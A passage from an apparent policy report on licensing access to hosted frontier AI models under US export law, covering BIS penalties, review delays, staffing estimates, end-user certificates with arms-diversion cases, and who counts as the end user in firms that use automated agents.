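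Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He conceded nothing about the law, so the department can send another such letter to any developer on the same legal theory. A developer would have trouble getting a court ruling before such a requirement was withdrawn. This one lasted 18 days, and a federal court can easily take longer than that to decide on an injunction.

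### Why a list of Americans needs consent or a new law

Export law applies only when an item leaves the country or a foreign person receives it. If Lutnick's legal theory was sound, his first letter applied to different users of Mythos 5 as follows.

| User | Did Anthropic need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer in Toronto | Yes, as an export |
| A Canadian on a work visa at a bank in Ohio | Yes, as a deemed export |
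| A US citizen working from London | Probably, since the letter also covered sending the model abroad |
| A US citizen or permanent resident at the bank in Ohio | No |

If all eleven named employees of the hypothetical hospital network are American and work in the United States, BIS has no basis for requiring a licence, however dangerous the model is. A criminal gang of American citizens in Ohio would fall outside export law for the same reason.

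Under export law, therefore, the organisations on the Mythos 5 list of 26 June had never needed a licence for their American staff, and neither had the thousands of American companies that Lutnick left out. Those companies had no access to Mythos 5 either because Anthropic could not separate their American users from their foreign ones or because it preferred to stay within the list it had negotiated.

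The GPT-5.6 list had even less legal basis, since no known licence requirement applied to the model. Trump's June executive order expressly did not create one. A second Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one by order without authority from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped it from trying.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework that followed in August voluntary "in name only". The framework is voluntary in law, since no official can fine OpenAI for serving an unapproved bank in Ohio. But the phrase fairly describes the bargaining, because an official with the power to send an is-informed letter can cut off all of a developer's foreign customers in an evening.

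The developer can leave an arrangement like this, a new administration can drop it, and a refused customer has no licence decision to appeal. To bind American customers, Congress would have to pass a law that defines the models it covers and gives an agency the power to approve their users.

### Penalties and the pace of cases

Where export law does apply, the penalties are severe. Section 4819 of the Export Control Reform Act sets a maximum criminal fine of $1 million for each wilful violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. The civil maximum for each violation is $300,000, adjusted upwards for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke a company's licences and ban it from exporting.

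Applied Materials, which makes machines for chip factories, had a customer that was added to the Entity List. The company moved assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea and treated them as foreign-made. BIS concluded that the company's staff had used a test from import law that does not appear in the export regulations. In February 2026, the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-highest penalty in BIS's history, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). This was the civil maximum, twice the transactions' value of about $126 million.

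For hosted access, the fixed amount would often matter more. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, and twice that is $480, so the maximum would be the fixed amount of $300,000 or slightly more. The total would depend on how BIS counts violations. If it treated each unlicensed foreign user as one violation, a provider with a thousand of them could owe $300 million. If it counted each question separately, the total would be implausibly large.

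The case against Cadence Design Systems is closer to a model provider's situation. Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips, and its customers included a Chinese organisation called Central South CAD Center. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" that this was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. BIS also found that Cadence went on to supply a related organisation after its own lawyers noticed the connection and worked to drop the customer. In July 2025 Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. The penalties and forfeitures totalled $140 million.

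Such cases take years. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, examined BIS's work on exports to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The resulting *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that BIS had opened 290 cases and closed only 7, or about 2%. The auditors had planned to assess how BIS prosecutes violations but dropped that part because so few cases had finished.

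BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case, so most cases opened during a two-year period would still be open at the end of it. The figures therefore don't show that 98% of the cases failed. But taking that long is a serious problem when the item is an AI model. At that pace, a case about misuse of GPT-5.6 during its 13-day preview in June 2026 would end in 2030 or 2031.

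More staff might shorten cases. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team. Even if cases took half as long, they would be decided long after newer models had replaced the ones at issue. A fine could still deter other companies, but it would come too late to protect anyone from the model that led to the case.

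### Cutting off a customer

A provider of hosted access can close an account while misuse is still going on, without a court order, an inspector or the customer's cooperation.

Finding every route by which a customer reaches a model can be difficult. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published by the law firm Greenberg Traurig after the June shutdown, lists places for companies to check. A company's internal tools, coding environments and automated agents may all call the model, and some of them switch to the newest version automatically. Another vendor's service may also pass requests to the model under a different name. A provider that closes a customer's account therefore has to make sure that the customer cannot keep using the model through a reseller's account.

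Withdrawing access quickly makes the process less fair. Before BIS fines a company, investigators gather evidence and the company can contest the charges. A provider may close an account because of an automated alert, even though a security team testing its own systems sends many of the same requests as an attacker. Legion lost its access without being accused of anything. A sensible arrangement would let the provider suspend an account at once, then give the customer reasons and a decision from a human reviewer within a few days, because a hospital in the middle of repairing its systems could not wait much longer.

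Withdrawal also leaves the customer with everything it has already received. An exploit saved on the customer's disk still works after the account closes, and so does a rival model trained on the provider's answers. But the provider's logs may show which flaws its model found for that customer. The provider can then warn the maintainers of the affected software, who can try to publish a patch before anyone uses the exploit. A machine-tool maker has no comparable record of what a diverted machine has produced.

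The threat of withdrawal deters customers more when they have more to lose. A thief who needs one exploit loses almost nothing if the provider closes the account the next morning. Exclusion from a single model also matters little if a competitor soon sells something similar. A bank or security company that wants early access to every new model for years has much more to lose. The standing "trusted partner" programme could therefore deter breaches better than a list for one model, provided that members who commit them actually lose their place.

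### Why the provider acts as gatekeeper

The duty to get an export licence falls on the exporter, which for a hosted model is the provider. So Lutnick's threat of criminal charges, reported in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, was aimed at Anthropic and not at its users. This makes enforcement much easier for the government, which can put pressure on a handful of American companies and leave them to deal with millions of accounts, many of them abroad.

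The provider cannot protect itself by not asking about its customers. Cadence got into trouble over what it had reason to know about its customer. BIS's November chip rule similarly requires exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect owners in the countries of concern. If BIS applied the same standard to models, a provider would need to know who owns each corporate customer as well as who logs in.

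Customers would take on some of this duty. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may make a deemed export if its foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool. If its customer-service software sends requests to the model, the bank in Ohio would have to know the nationality of everyone who uses that software.

A provider also risks a large fine and perhaps prosecution if it serves the wrong customer, but loses only a subscription if it turns away an honest one. Providers will therefore tend to refuse doubtful cases, with Anthropic's shutdown in June the extreme example. Applicants who are foreign, small or hard to verify will suffer most.

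Two House members proposed a milder approach for cloud companies in June. Their Cloud Security Act, which covers rented computing power, would let these companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A similar arrangement for models would be useful mainly because one provider rarely knows that another has just cut off the same customer.

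With a voluntary list, the provider can enforce only its contract. It can close an account or sue for breach of its terms, and the police can act if someone commits a computer crime. But if an approved American contractor lends a password to an American friend, nobody has broken export law, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no violation to pursue.

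## Reviewing applications: time, staff and throughput

If Congress gave an agency the power to approve every user of a dangerous model, officials would have to read the applications. BIS has reviewed export license applications for decades. Its average review took 38 days in the 2023 fiscal year and 62 days in 2025. The 2025 average is almost as long as the 63 days between Anthropic's releases of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

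### One application, day by day

When an American firm applies for a license to sell a controlled radar to an airport in Malaysia, the review period starts when BIS registers the application in its electronic licensing system, which may be later than the day the firm sends it. If a defect prevents registration and BIS cannot reach the firm to correct it, BIS returns the application and treats any new version as a new application.

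After registration, each step has its own deadline under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Defense, Energy and State recommend approval or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
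| A department that objects can appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department that objects can appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department that objects can appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The deadlines add up to exactly 90 days, so a case that goes through every stage has no time to spare. Few cases get that far. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases that year, equal to 1.6% of the applications BIS processed, and only 45 went on to the Advisory Committee. The first appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official or a stand-in, and later ones must come from the head of the department.

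If the Defense Department doubts that the airport is the radar's real user and BIS asks for a visit, the clock stops, as it does while the firm answers questions or a foreign government gives assurances. BIS must request the visit within five days of deciding it is necessary, and officials must report their analysis within five days. The visit itself has no deadline, so an application can take far longer than 90 days without breaking the rule.

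Visits cause few of the delays, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed only 54 visits before licensing decisions in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

### Where files wait

Applications also spend some of their processing time waiting. In a survey for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, exporters complained of long waits before BIS assigned a licensing officer. Several said that applications to export to China had then stalled at final approval while BIS's leaders settled their policy.

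An agency's leaders can also halt the whole queue of applications. In February 2025, Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted a chip industry message saying that BIS had no formal freeze, but that licensing officers had put some applications on "hold" while the new leadership conducted a review. Export Compliance Daily reported that by June, BIS had lifted and reinstated a pause on new applications several times.

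Kessler, the head of BIS, has insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Kessler's predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, and spending five minutes on each would take more than eight hours, so Kessler presumably looks closely at only some of them. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that the administration had taken more control without causing a backlog.

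It is also unclear how well the appeals process works. An application that the departments disagree about can't move until the Operating Committee takes it up. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in a letter whether that committee and the Advisory Committee were still meeting regularly (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

### Caseload and staff

GAO found that BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53%. Export Administration, the arm of BIS that reviews them, had 217 funded posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. BIS as a whole gained 182 posts over those years, but most went to enforcement and to a new office for the security of communications technology. The number of applications per Export Administration post rose from about 114 to 174.

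Some of the arm's other work shrank; requests to classify items, for example, fell by a third. GAO could not say how many people the arm needed, because BIS's figures did not show how long each task took. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after 2017.

In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 32,365 applications (85%), returned 4,998 without action (13%) and refused 580 (2%). BIS may return an application when the applicant has not supplied enough information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the approval rate depends on whether returned applications are counted. Excluding them raises the rate to 98%.

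BIS therefore refused about one application in 65. This rate understates the review's effect, since exporters who expect a refusal may not apply and many approvals carry conditions. But staff spend most of their time on applicants they end up approving. If a licensing scheme for AI models refused customers at the same rate, it would make about 64 acceptable customers wait for each one it kept out.

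In calendar 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications, roughly 20% fewer than in fiscal 2023. Staff losses are one possible cause. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the licensing arm's 218 employees had left since early 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers. Other possible causes are the 43-day federal government shutdown in late 2025 and a fall in applications received, which the person familiar with BIS's operations put at 15% from 2024.

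The departures and pauses of 2025 also cannot account for most of the slowdown, because the average review time had already reached 60 days in 2024. BIS has not explained that earlier rise.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have more applications to review because its November 2026 chip rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies that meet reporting rules are exempt. BIS got a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement. If BIS also licensed model customers, the same reviewers would have to handle those applications.

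### Why exporters report longer waits

CSIS surveyed exporters between January and March 2026 and got 31 substantive responses. Of those who gave review times, 56% reported an average above 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. Only 22% reported an average within the 90-day limit.

These figures overstate the typical wait. CSIS recruited through three trade associations that want faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences had more reason to answer. About two thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all were large companies. The percentages are consistent with 27 answers, so "56%" probably means 15 companies. CSIS acknowledges most of these limits.

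The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business in China, surveyed 31 firms that July. Zheng reports in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* that two thirds had licences pending for at least three months and 31% had some pending for one to two years. This sample is just as small and has a similar bias.

Still, the surveys capture ongoing delays that the official average leaves out, because BIS averages only the applications it has finished. If it decides 90 applications in 30 days each and leaves ten others on hold, the reported average stays at 30 days until it decides some of those ten, even if that takes two years.

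Applications to export to China have long taken more time than others. Reuters reported that they averaged 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with 40 days for all applications. In the CSIS survey, the median was 210 days for firms with China as a main market and 135 days for the other firms, of which there were only seven.

Both surveys also found complaints about slow deemed export licences. If BIS licensed a model under export law, American companies would need many deemed export licences for their foreign staff. A bank could start using the model for its main purpose within days, while its foreign engineers waited months for their licences.

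### Split records and dropped conditions

GAO found that the departments reviewing an application do not all have the same information. BIS works in an unclassified system, while Defense, Energy and State use a classified one. BIS's reports on whether foreign buyers are trustworthy are kept on a separate classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy officials do not always know that such a report exists.

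Officials have sometimes recommended refusing an application just to get more information, because BIS shares more once there is a dispute. Some of the 614 cases before the Operating Committee may therefore have been started to get information. If AI licensing worked the same way, a hospital applying for a model could lose weeks even if nobody objected to its application.

Defense officials also told GAO of seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases. It said the conditions in three of them repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those in the other two covered items or uses that were not part of the deal.

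BIS may have been right about all five, but it did not consult the Defense Department, whose officials discovered the changes when they looked up the old licences as precedents. With a licence for a model, a reviewer might agree to approval mainly because of a condition such as keeping logs or excluding an outside contractor. Removing that condition without telling the reviewer would undo the agreement.

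The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations to give reviewers all relevant information and to consult them before changing conditions. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 39 to 5 to approve a bill to modernise BIS's computer systems.

### The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), BIS "should" decide within 90 days of an applicant submitting the form, so the time before registration would count toward the 90 days. If BIS had not decided after 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant why.

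The bill would also require quarterly figures on how many applications are at each stage: received, on hold, with another department, signed off by a licensing officer, countersigned or validated. BIS would report medians as well as averages, broken down by country and type of item. GAO would audit the whole process.

The committee approved the bill by 44 votes to none (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June its sponsor tried to attach it to a larger House bill (Meeks, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

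These figures would make it much easier to tell whether a delay comes from a shortage of reviewers or a deliberate hold. But the bill adds no licensing officers and sets no penalty for late decisions. Current rules have the same weakness. A department loses its chance to object if it takes more than 30 days, but an application is not automatically approved if BIS takes more than 90.

If an overloaded agency misses its deadline for reviewing an application, automatic approval would be risky for a model that can write exploits, because an applicant could gain access just by waiting. Automatic refusal would deny access to defenders because of the agency's delay. A review deadline therefore only works if the agency has enough staff to meet it.

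### How many reviewers a model would need

At the 2023 pace of 174 applications per post, a model scheme would need the following staff.

| Applications in a year | Posts |
|---|---|
| 20, the first GPT-5.6 list | 0.1 |
| 100, roughly the Mythos 5 list | 0.6 |
| 7,200, the outside people and teams credited with finding a software flaw in 2024 | 41 |
| 100,000 | 575 |
| 300,000, in the range of Anthropic's estimate of who will need advanced cyber tools | 1,724 |

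These are rough figures. The 218 posts at Export Administration cover rule-writing and treaty work as well as licensing. The calculation assumes that a model scheme would need the same proportion of support staff, and it leaves out the reviewers at Defense, Energy and State.

An application for access to an AI model could be quicker to review than an export application, because every applicant wants the same product and reviewers don't have to look up its technical description. But nearly half of BIS's 2023 caseload was firearms and military items such as aircraft parts, with much of that trade going to allies such as Canada and Japan, and a small security firm that has never applied for anything would take more checking than a regular buyer in that trade.

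Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the number of applications waiting at any one time:

pending cases = arrivals per day × days each one waits

With the number of processed applications standing in for arrivals, the estimates are:

- 2023: 104 a day × 38 days ≈ 3,950 pending
- 2025: 83.6 a day × 62 days ≈ 5,180 pending

The queue grew by nearly a third even though BIS was processing fewer applications. Little's law assumes that arrivals and decisions balance over time. If more applications arrived in 2025 than BIS finished, or if many sat on hold, the real queue was longer than this estimate.

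That is about 18 open applications per post in the licensing arm in 2023 and 24 in 2025. In 2023 the arm finished one application per post about every one and a half working days, so applications must have spent most of the 38 days waiting, either in a queue at BIS or with another department.

If 100,000 model applications arrived evenly over a year, about 10,400 applicants would be waiting on any given day at the 2023 processing speed, and about 17,000 at the 2025 speed.

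Customers apply when a model comes out, so applications would arrive unevenly. If all 100,000 customers applied in launch week, the staff in 575 posts would need a year to review them, and the applicant in the middle of the queue would wait six months. Reviewing them all within 30 days would take about 7,000 posts, twelve times as many as all of BIS had in 2024.

### Review times and model releases

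A delayed licence does more harm for a model than for a machine tool because the model becomes outdated sooner. Suppose Anthropic's customers had needed licences for Mythos Preview, and a hospital network had applied on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model.

| Length of review | Decision date | State of the market |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | 15 May | Mythos Preview was still Anthropic's strongest model |
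| 62 days | 8 June | Anthropic released Mythos 5 the next day |
| 90 days | 6 July | GPT-5.6 went on general sale three days later |
| 180 days | 4 October | GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for 12 weeks |

If its review had taken the average time for 2025, the network would have had Anthropic's newest model for one day before the next one came out. The approval would still have been useful, since old models continue to find flaws. But a 90-day review would have used up nearly all of the defenders' lead.

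The formal procedure would also have been too slow for the June restrictions. If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve a foreign customer on the day of Lutnick's letter, and BIS had registered the application at once, the other departments could have taken until 21 July to answer. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by 1 July the Commerce Department had cleared both models to return. The government kept pace with the companies that summer by negotiating with them directly instead of using the normal review.

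### Customer, model or capability level

The mismatch is worst if each licence covers one model. Lutnick's letter of 26 June worked this way, clearing Mythos 5 but not the weaker Fable 5 (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*). If the government restricted four models a year, 100,000 customers would have to make 400,000 applications. Reviewing them at BIS's 2023 pace would take about 2,300 posts.

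Most of the facts in an application do not change with the model. A hospital network that applies for one model in June and another in October may have the same owners, staff and security arrangements both times. Licensing the customer, rather than approving each model separately, would let officials check these facts once and then review only changes. But it would also commit them to allowing access to models that do not exist yet. An organisation that can be trusted with a tool for finding software flaws may not have good enough security for one that breaks into networks by itself.

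A licence for a capability level would avoid much of this problem. Officials would approve the hospital for models up to a certain score on tests of hacking ability, and the hospital could use new models within that limit without applying again. A stronger model would require a further check, mainly of the hospital's security. OpenAI's three levels of access are a rough precedent.

Measuring the model and setting the levels are the difficult steps. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 201 days to answer requests to classify items in fiscal 2023, far longer than it took to decide on a licence. At that speed, a new model would be out of date before its level was known.

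The June executive order offers a way round this. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the government's 30-day preview under the order comes before any other "trusted partner" gets the model. Officials could assign the level during the preview, so customers would not have to wait for it separately. They would also have to publish the levels, whereas the order's threshold is classified.

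Licensing each customer up to a stated capability level therefore seems the best of these options. Officials would test each model once and review each customer occasionally, instead of reviewing every customer again for every model.

### Small lists and faster software

Supporters of individual approval can fairly reply that the government has never tried to review 100,000 model customers. It approved about 20 partners by name for GPT-5.6 and cleared the wider release within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. One full-time reviewer could get through even the Mythos 5 list in less than a year.

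At that size, senior officials' time might be the limit, but staff numbers are not. Axios reported that Lutnick discussed the GPT-5.6 release with Altman in person. A cabinet secretary can do that for a couple of models a year, but probably not for every new release from several companies.

The lists were also small because most potential customers had no way to apply. Thousands of defenders who might have wanted GPT-5.6 in June do not appear in any backlog, but they also had to wait 13 days, which did them little harm. Just Security points out, however, that the executive order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners' early access can last. A short list becomes harder to justify the longer it stays in force.

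Software could handle part of a longer list. OpenAI used automated identity checks to open its scheme to thousands of people, and BIS already screens applications against internal watch lists. Programs could also reject incomplete forms on the first day and show every department the same file. These changes would help most with simple cases, which a standing permission for a whole class of customers could remove from the queue.

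Software would do much less to speed up the applications that wait longest. If an application is on hold because leaders have not decided their policy on China, faster screening only means that the hold starts sooner. According to Bloomberg's sources, Kessler now has a computer system that speeds up his own checks but also lets him block any licence.

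## End-user certificates and identity checks

Faster software can't verify that an application is true. In a foreign sale, the main evidence of who will use the goods is usually a document signed by the buyer or its government. Arms dealers have forged, bought and misused these documents for decades, and UN investigators and German courts have recorded how.

### What the documents contain

An end-user certificate identifies at least the goods, the destination country and the end user. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths, 2010) compares the guidelines of the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. All three call for the exporter's and end user's details, the quantity or value, the intended use, the date, and the name, position and signature of the end user's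 representative. The end user should also promise to use the goods only for the declared purpose.

All three include a ban on re-export and details of any middlemen as optional items. Only the Wassenaar list includes the buyer's agreement to on-site inspections, which is also optional.

When a foreign state buys arms, one of its own ministries normally issues the certificate. The exporting country can ask that ministry whether the document is real, often through its embassy. Sweden also supplies its own forms, printed on banknote paper. The customer fills in the form and returns a signed copy through the Swedish embassy in the customer's country.

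A private company signs its own statement. For dual-use goods, the American version is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, which the buyer can make on Form BIS-711 or on its own letterhead. According to BIS, the statement describes the importer and the planned use, and assures that nobody will misuse, transfer or re-export the technology in breach of US rules. Exporters must submit it with applications for certain groups of countries. Under US federal regulations, both the company receiving the goods and the purchaser complete it. No foreign government vouches for either of them, so the statement's reliability depends on whoever signs it.

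### What a promise not to re-export is worth

Promises about re-export vary in strength. Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008) ranks them from strict to weak:

1. The buyer may never re-export the goods.
2. The buyer needs the exporting state's permission.
3. The buyer may re-export without permission, but only to certain countries.
4. The buyer needs permission only from its own government.
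5. The buyer only has to notify the exporting state.

The promise adds little to the legal duties of a private buyer of American dual-use goods, because US export rules already cover re-exports. It is mainly useful as evidence, since a buyer who signed it can hardly claim not to have known the rule. If a foreign government breaks its promise, the exporting country can refuse further sales but has little prospect of prosecuting the officials who signed.

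The people bound by a licence's conditions may not know about them. When GAO visited 25 foreign companies for a 2004 report, only five had a copy of the conditions on the licence for their goods. The Commerce Department did not require exporters to pass the conditions on in writing, but generally agreed with GAO's recommendation to start requiring it. A model provider can easily solve this problem by showing the conditions to each user at login.

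### Forged certificates

In 2000, Liberia wanted combat helicopters but was under a UN arms embargo. Kyrgyzstan sold two to Pecos, a Guinean-registered company that presented a certificate naming the Guinean government as the final buyer. The certificate was forged, according to Human Rights Watch's *Illegal Dealings*, which draws on a UN panel's investigation and its own. The panel found that Pecos was a front company that had repeatedly supplied false certificates to hide Liberia's purchases. The panel's chairman told the UN Security Council's *4405th meeting* (2001) that the panel had documented five cases of embargo violations in detail.

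Both helicopters went to Slovakia for repair. The first left in August 2000, and the panel strongly suspected that it ended up in Liberia. Slovak customs seized the second in February 2001 after a tip-off. That August, one of the partners in Pecos returned to the repair company with a new certificate, which claimed that the helicopter now belonged to Namibia and misspelled Pecos as "Pacos". The repair company used it to apply for an export licence without asking for further checks.

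Licensing officers have missed obvious mistakes in forged certificates. The Small Arms Survey describes a Polish officer who approved a sale to the "People's Democratic Republic of Yemen" two years after that country ceased to exist.

A call to the government named on the certificate would expose most forgeries. Many exporting governments did not make the call, and Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) suggests this was because asking questions made them less likely to make the sale. A model provider also loses revenue when it turns a customer away, though the threat of prosecution under export law gives it a reason to check.

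A certificate with parts left blank is also easy to abuse. Bromley and Griffiths reproduce one from 2005, allegedly from Equatorial Guinea, that does not name an exporter. Dealers in several countries could have used it to support separate applications. An approval for a model should therefore name the provider and the model as well as the customer.

### Genuine certificates with false content

Dealers can also buy a real certificate from a corrupt official. The Small Arms Survey reports prices from $200 for a Rwandan document to $2,000 for one signed by an official in Chad. Officials who sell at these prices will not vouch for the document, so a phone call still exposes the fraud. In rarer cases the official also promises to confirm the sale to anyone who checks, sometimes for a percentage of the deal.

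In February 1999, Burkina Faso gave Ukraine an end-user certificate for 68 tons of weapons, including surface-to-air missiles. The head of Burkina Faso's Presidential Guard signed it, certifying that the weapons were only for the country's defence ministry. The United Nations (2000) panel on Sierra Leone found that the weapons landed in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso's capital, on 13 March, and that an arms dealer's private jet began carrying them to Liberia three days later. The jet's VIP cabin had little room for cargo, so the jet made repeated trips over the next two weeks.

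Burkina Faso denied re-exporting anything and showed a panel member weapons that it said were from the shipment. But the speed of the transfer suggests that the certificate was false from the start.

Ukraine was more careful the following year, when Côte d'Ivoire ordered about five million cartridges. It took steps to authenticate the certificate and sent a representative to accompany the flight, but most of the ammunition still went on to Liberia in another plane. Authentication could only confirm that Côte d'Ivoire's head of state, General Robert Gueï, had signed the certificate, and Human Rights Watch explains that he was part of the scheme.

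### The Heckler & Koch rifles

A certificate with false content also raises the legal question of whether its promises are part of the licence. German courts had to decide this after the arms maker Heckler & Koch sold rifles and submachine guns to Mexico's defence ministry, which resold them to Mexican states for their police.

The German Foreign Office was concerned about human rights violations in some Mexican states. Certificates usually name only a country, but these listed individual states and left out the ones that worried the Foreign Office. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2021) says Mexican officials drew up the lists at the prompting of people working for the company, regardless of where the weapons were going. Between May 2006 and June 2009, weapons and parts worth €3.7 million went to states deliberately left off the lists. The licences covered more than 4,200 assault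 rifles, according to ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany*.

The licences themselves mentioned only Mexico, so the trial court in Stuttgart treated the list of states as a precondition for getting a licence and not as part of its content. The BGH found no legal error in this. Since the rifles had stayed in Mexico, the exports did not exceed the terms of the licences.

The sellers had still lied to get the licences, but this mattered under only one of the two laws involved. The War Weapons Control Act punishes exports without a licence. Under German administrative law, a licence obtained by deception is unlawful but remains valid until the authorities withdraw it, so the sellers had not exported without one. The Foreign Trade and Payments Act expressly treats a licence obtained by deception as no licence, and the BGH upheld the convictions under that act. The court said it was up to the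 legislature to close the gap in the War Weapons Control Act.

DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021) reported that two employees received suspended sentences of 22 and 17 months. The courts acquitted both over one group of exports. The export office had licensed those exports without needing or seeing the end-user certificate, so the false list had not deceived it.

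The obvious remedy is to make the promise a condition of the licence. GRIP's *Tackling (Arms)Diversion* notes that a certificate can be part of a licence's conditions, though the BGH left open whether German law would have allowed a restriction to particular Mexican states. A licence for a model could easily leave out the promise in the same way. If the hypothetical hospital network named eleven employees in its application but the approval named only the network, a twelfth employee could use the model without breaking any condition.

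### Buyers who lose control or change their plans

Even an honest end-user certificate cannot prevent goods from being captured after delivery. Bulgaria legally sold machine guns and rockets to Iraq between 2005 and 2011. Camello (2019) reports that Islamic State captured most of them when it took Mosul in June 2014.

It can be hard to tell whether an applicant for a certificate lied about their plans or changed them later. In early 2005, a Swiss import certificate helped a dealer get permission to export weapons from Bosnia, including 30,000 assault rifles. Only 4,272 of the rifles reached Switzerland, and most of the weapons that left Bosnia under the certificate went to Iraqi government forces. The dealer told the press that someone else had used the paperwork without his knowledge. Swiss officials had certified an intention to import the weapons, and learned too late where most of them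 had gone.

Each type of failure needs a different safeguard.

| Failure | Safeguard for exports | Equivalent for a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Ask the supposed issuer, using independently found contact details | Confirm the application with the company, and match each user to an identity document |
| Genuine document, false content | Get evidence from someone other than the signer, and make the promise a licence condition | Compare the stated use with the customer's requests |
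| Honest buyer who loses control or changes plans | Check again after delivery | Set an expiry date, require notice of new owners or staff, and close accounts when needed |

Better paperwork mainly addresses the first problem. When the UN Secretary-General proposed standardising end-user certificates in 2008, the United States warned that illicit brokers could forge them and argued for inspections before and after shipment. The European Union adopted common features for small-arms certificates in 2021, as WorldECR's *New EU approach to end-user certificates ‘will reduce risk of SALW diversion’* (2021) reported. A common format makes crude forgeries easier to spot, but it would not have helped in General Gueï's case.

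### What AI providers check

OpenAI's scheme relies mostly on identity checks, while Anthropic has looked at an organisation's security. Identity checks are good at exposing invented people but much weaker against a real person who lies about their purpose or takes money to open an account for someone else. The dealers who bought genuine certificates for a few hundred dollars used the same method.

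The customer's stated purpose is in effect a private end-user statement, but the provider can compare it with the customer's requests. This only works if the stated purpose is specific, because "security research" would cover almost any request an attacker might make.

An identity check is also useful after misuse. The provider can recognise a banned user who tries to open another account with a new email address, and the police have a name to investigate.

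### Who is the end user in a firm of 5,000?

A hypothetical American software firm has 5,000 staff and a subsidiary in each of nine other countries. Its 40-person security team, which has members in all ten countries, wants to use a restricted model.

The simplest option is to treat the whole firm as the end user. Officials review one application, and the firm takes responsibility for everyone it gives access to. Lutnick's letter of 26 June took this approach, approving organisations together with their foreign employees. But the provider may then know only the firm's name, while any of 5,000 people could be sending the requests. It is also unclear whether the firm includes its subsidiaries. BIS's rules on end-user statements class a parent company and its subsidiary as separate entities. Under the same approach, the nine foreign subsidiaries might each need their own statement.

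Approving every employee would require the provider to check 5,000 people. If 15% of the staff were replaced each year, it would have to check another 750 annually, or about three every working day. Approving only the security team would require 40 checks at the start and about six a year after that.

An automated agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Suppose an engineer in Ohio sets an agent to search the firm's code overnight, and it posts its findings in a channel that colleagues in all ten countries read. The provider sees one account making thousands of requests at 3 a.m. and cannot tell who will read the results.

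An AI agent has no passport and cannot sign an end-user certificate, so it makes little sense to treat it as the end user. It acts for whoever set it to work. But a firm may have hundreds of agents, some of which start others, and all of them may share one API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to the provider. If the key leaked, a stranger could use it too.

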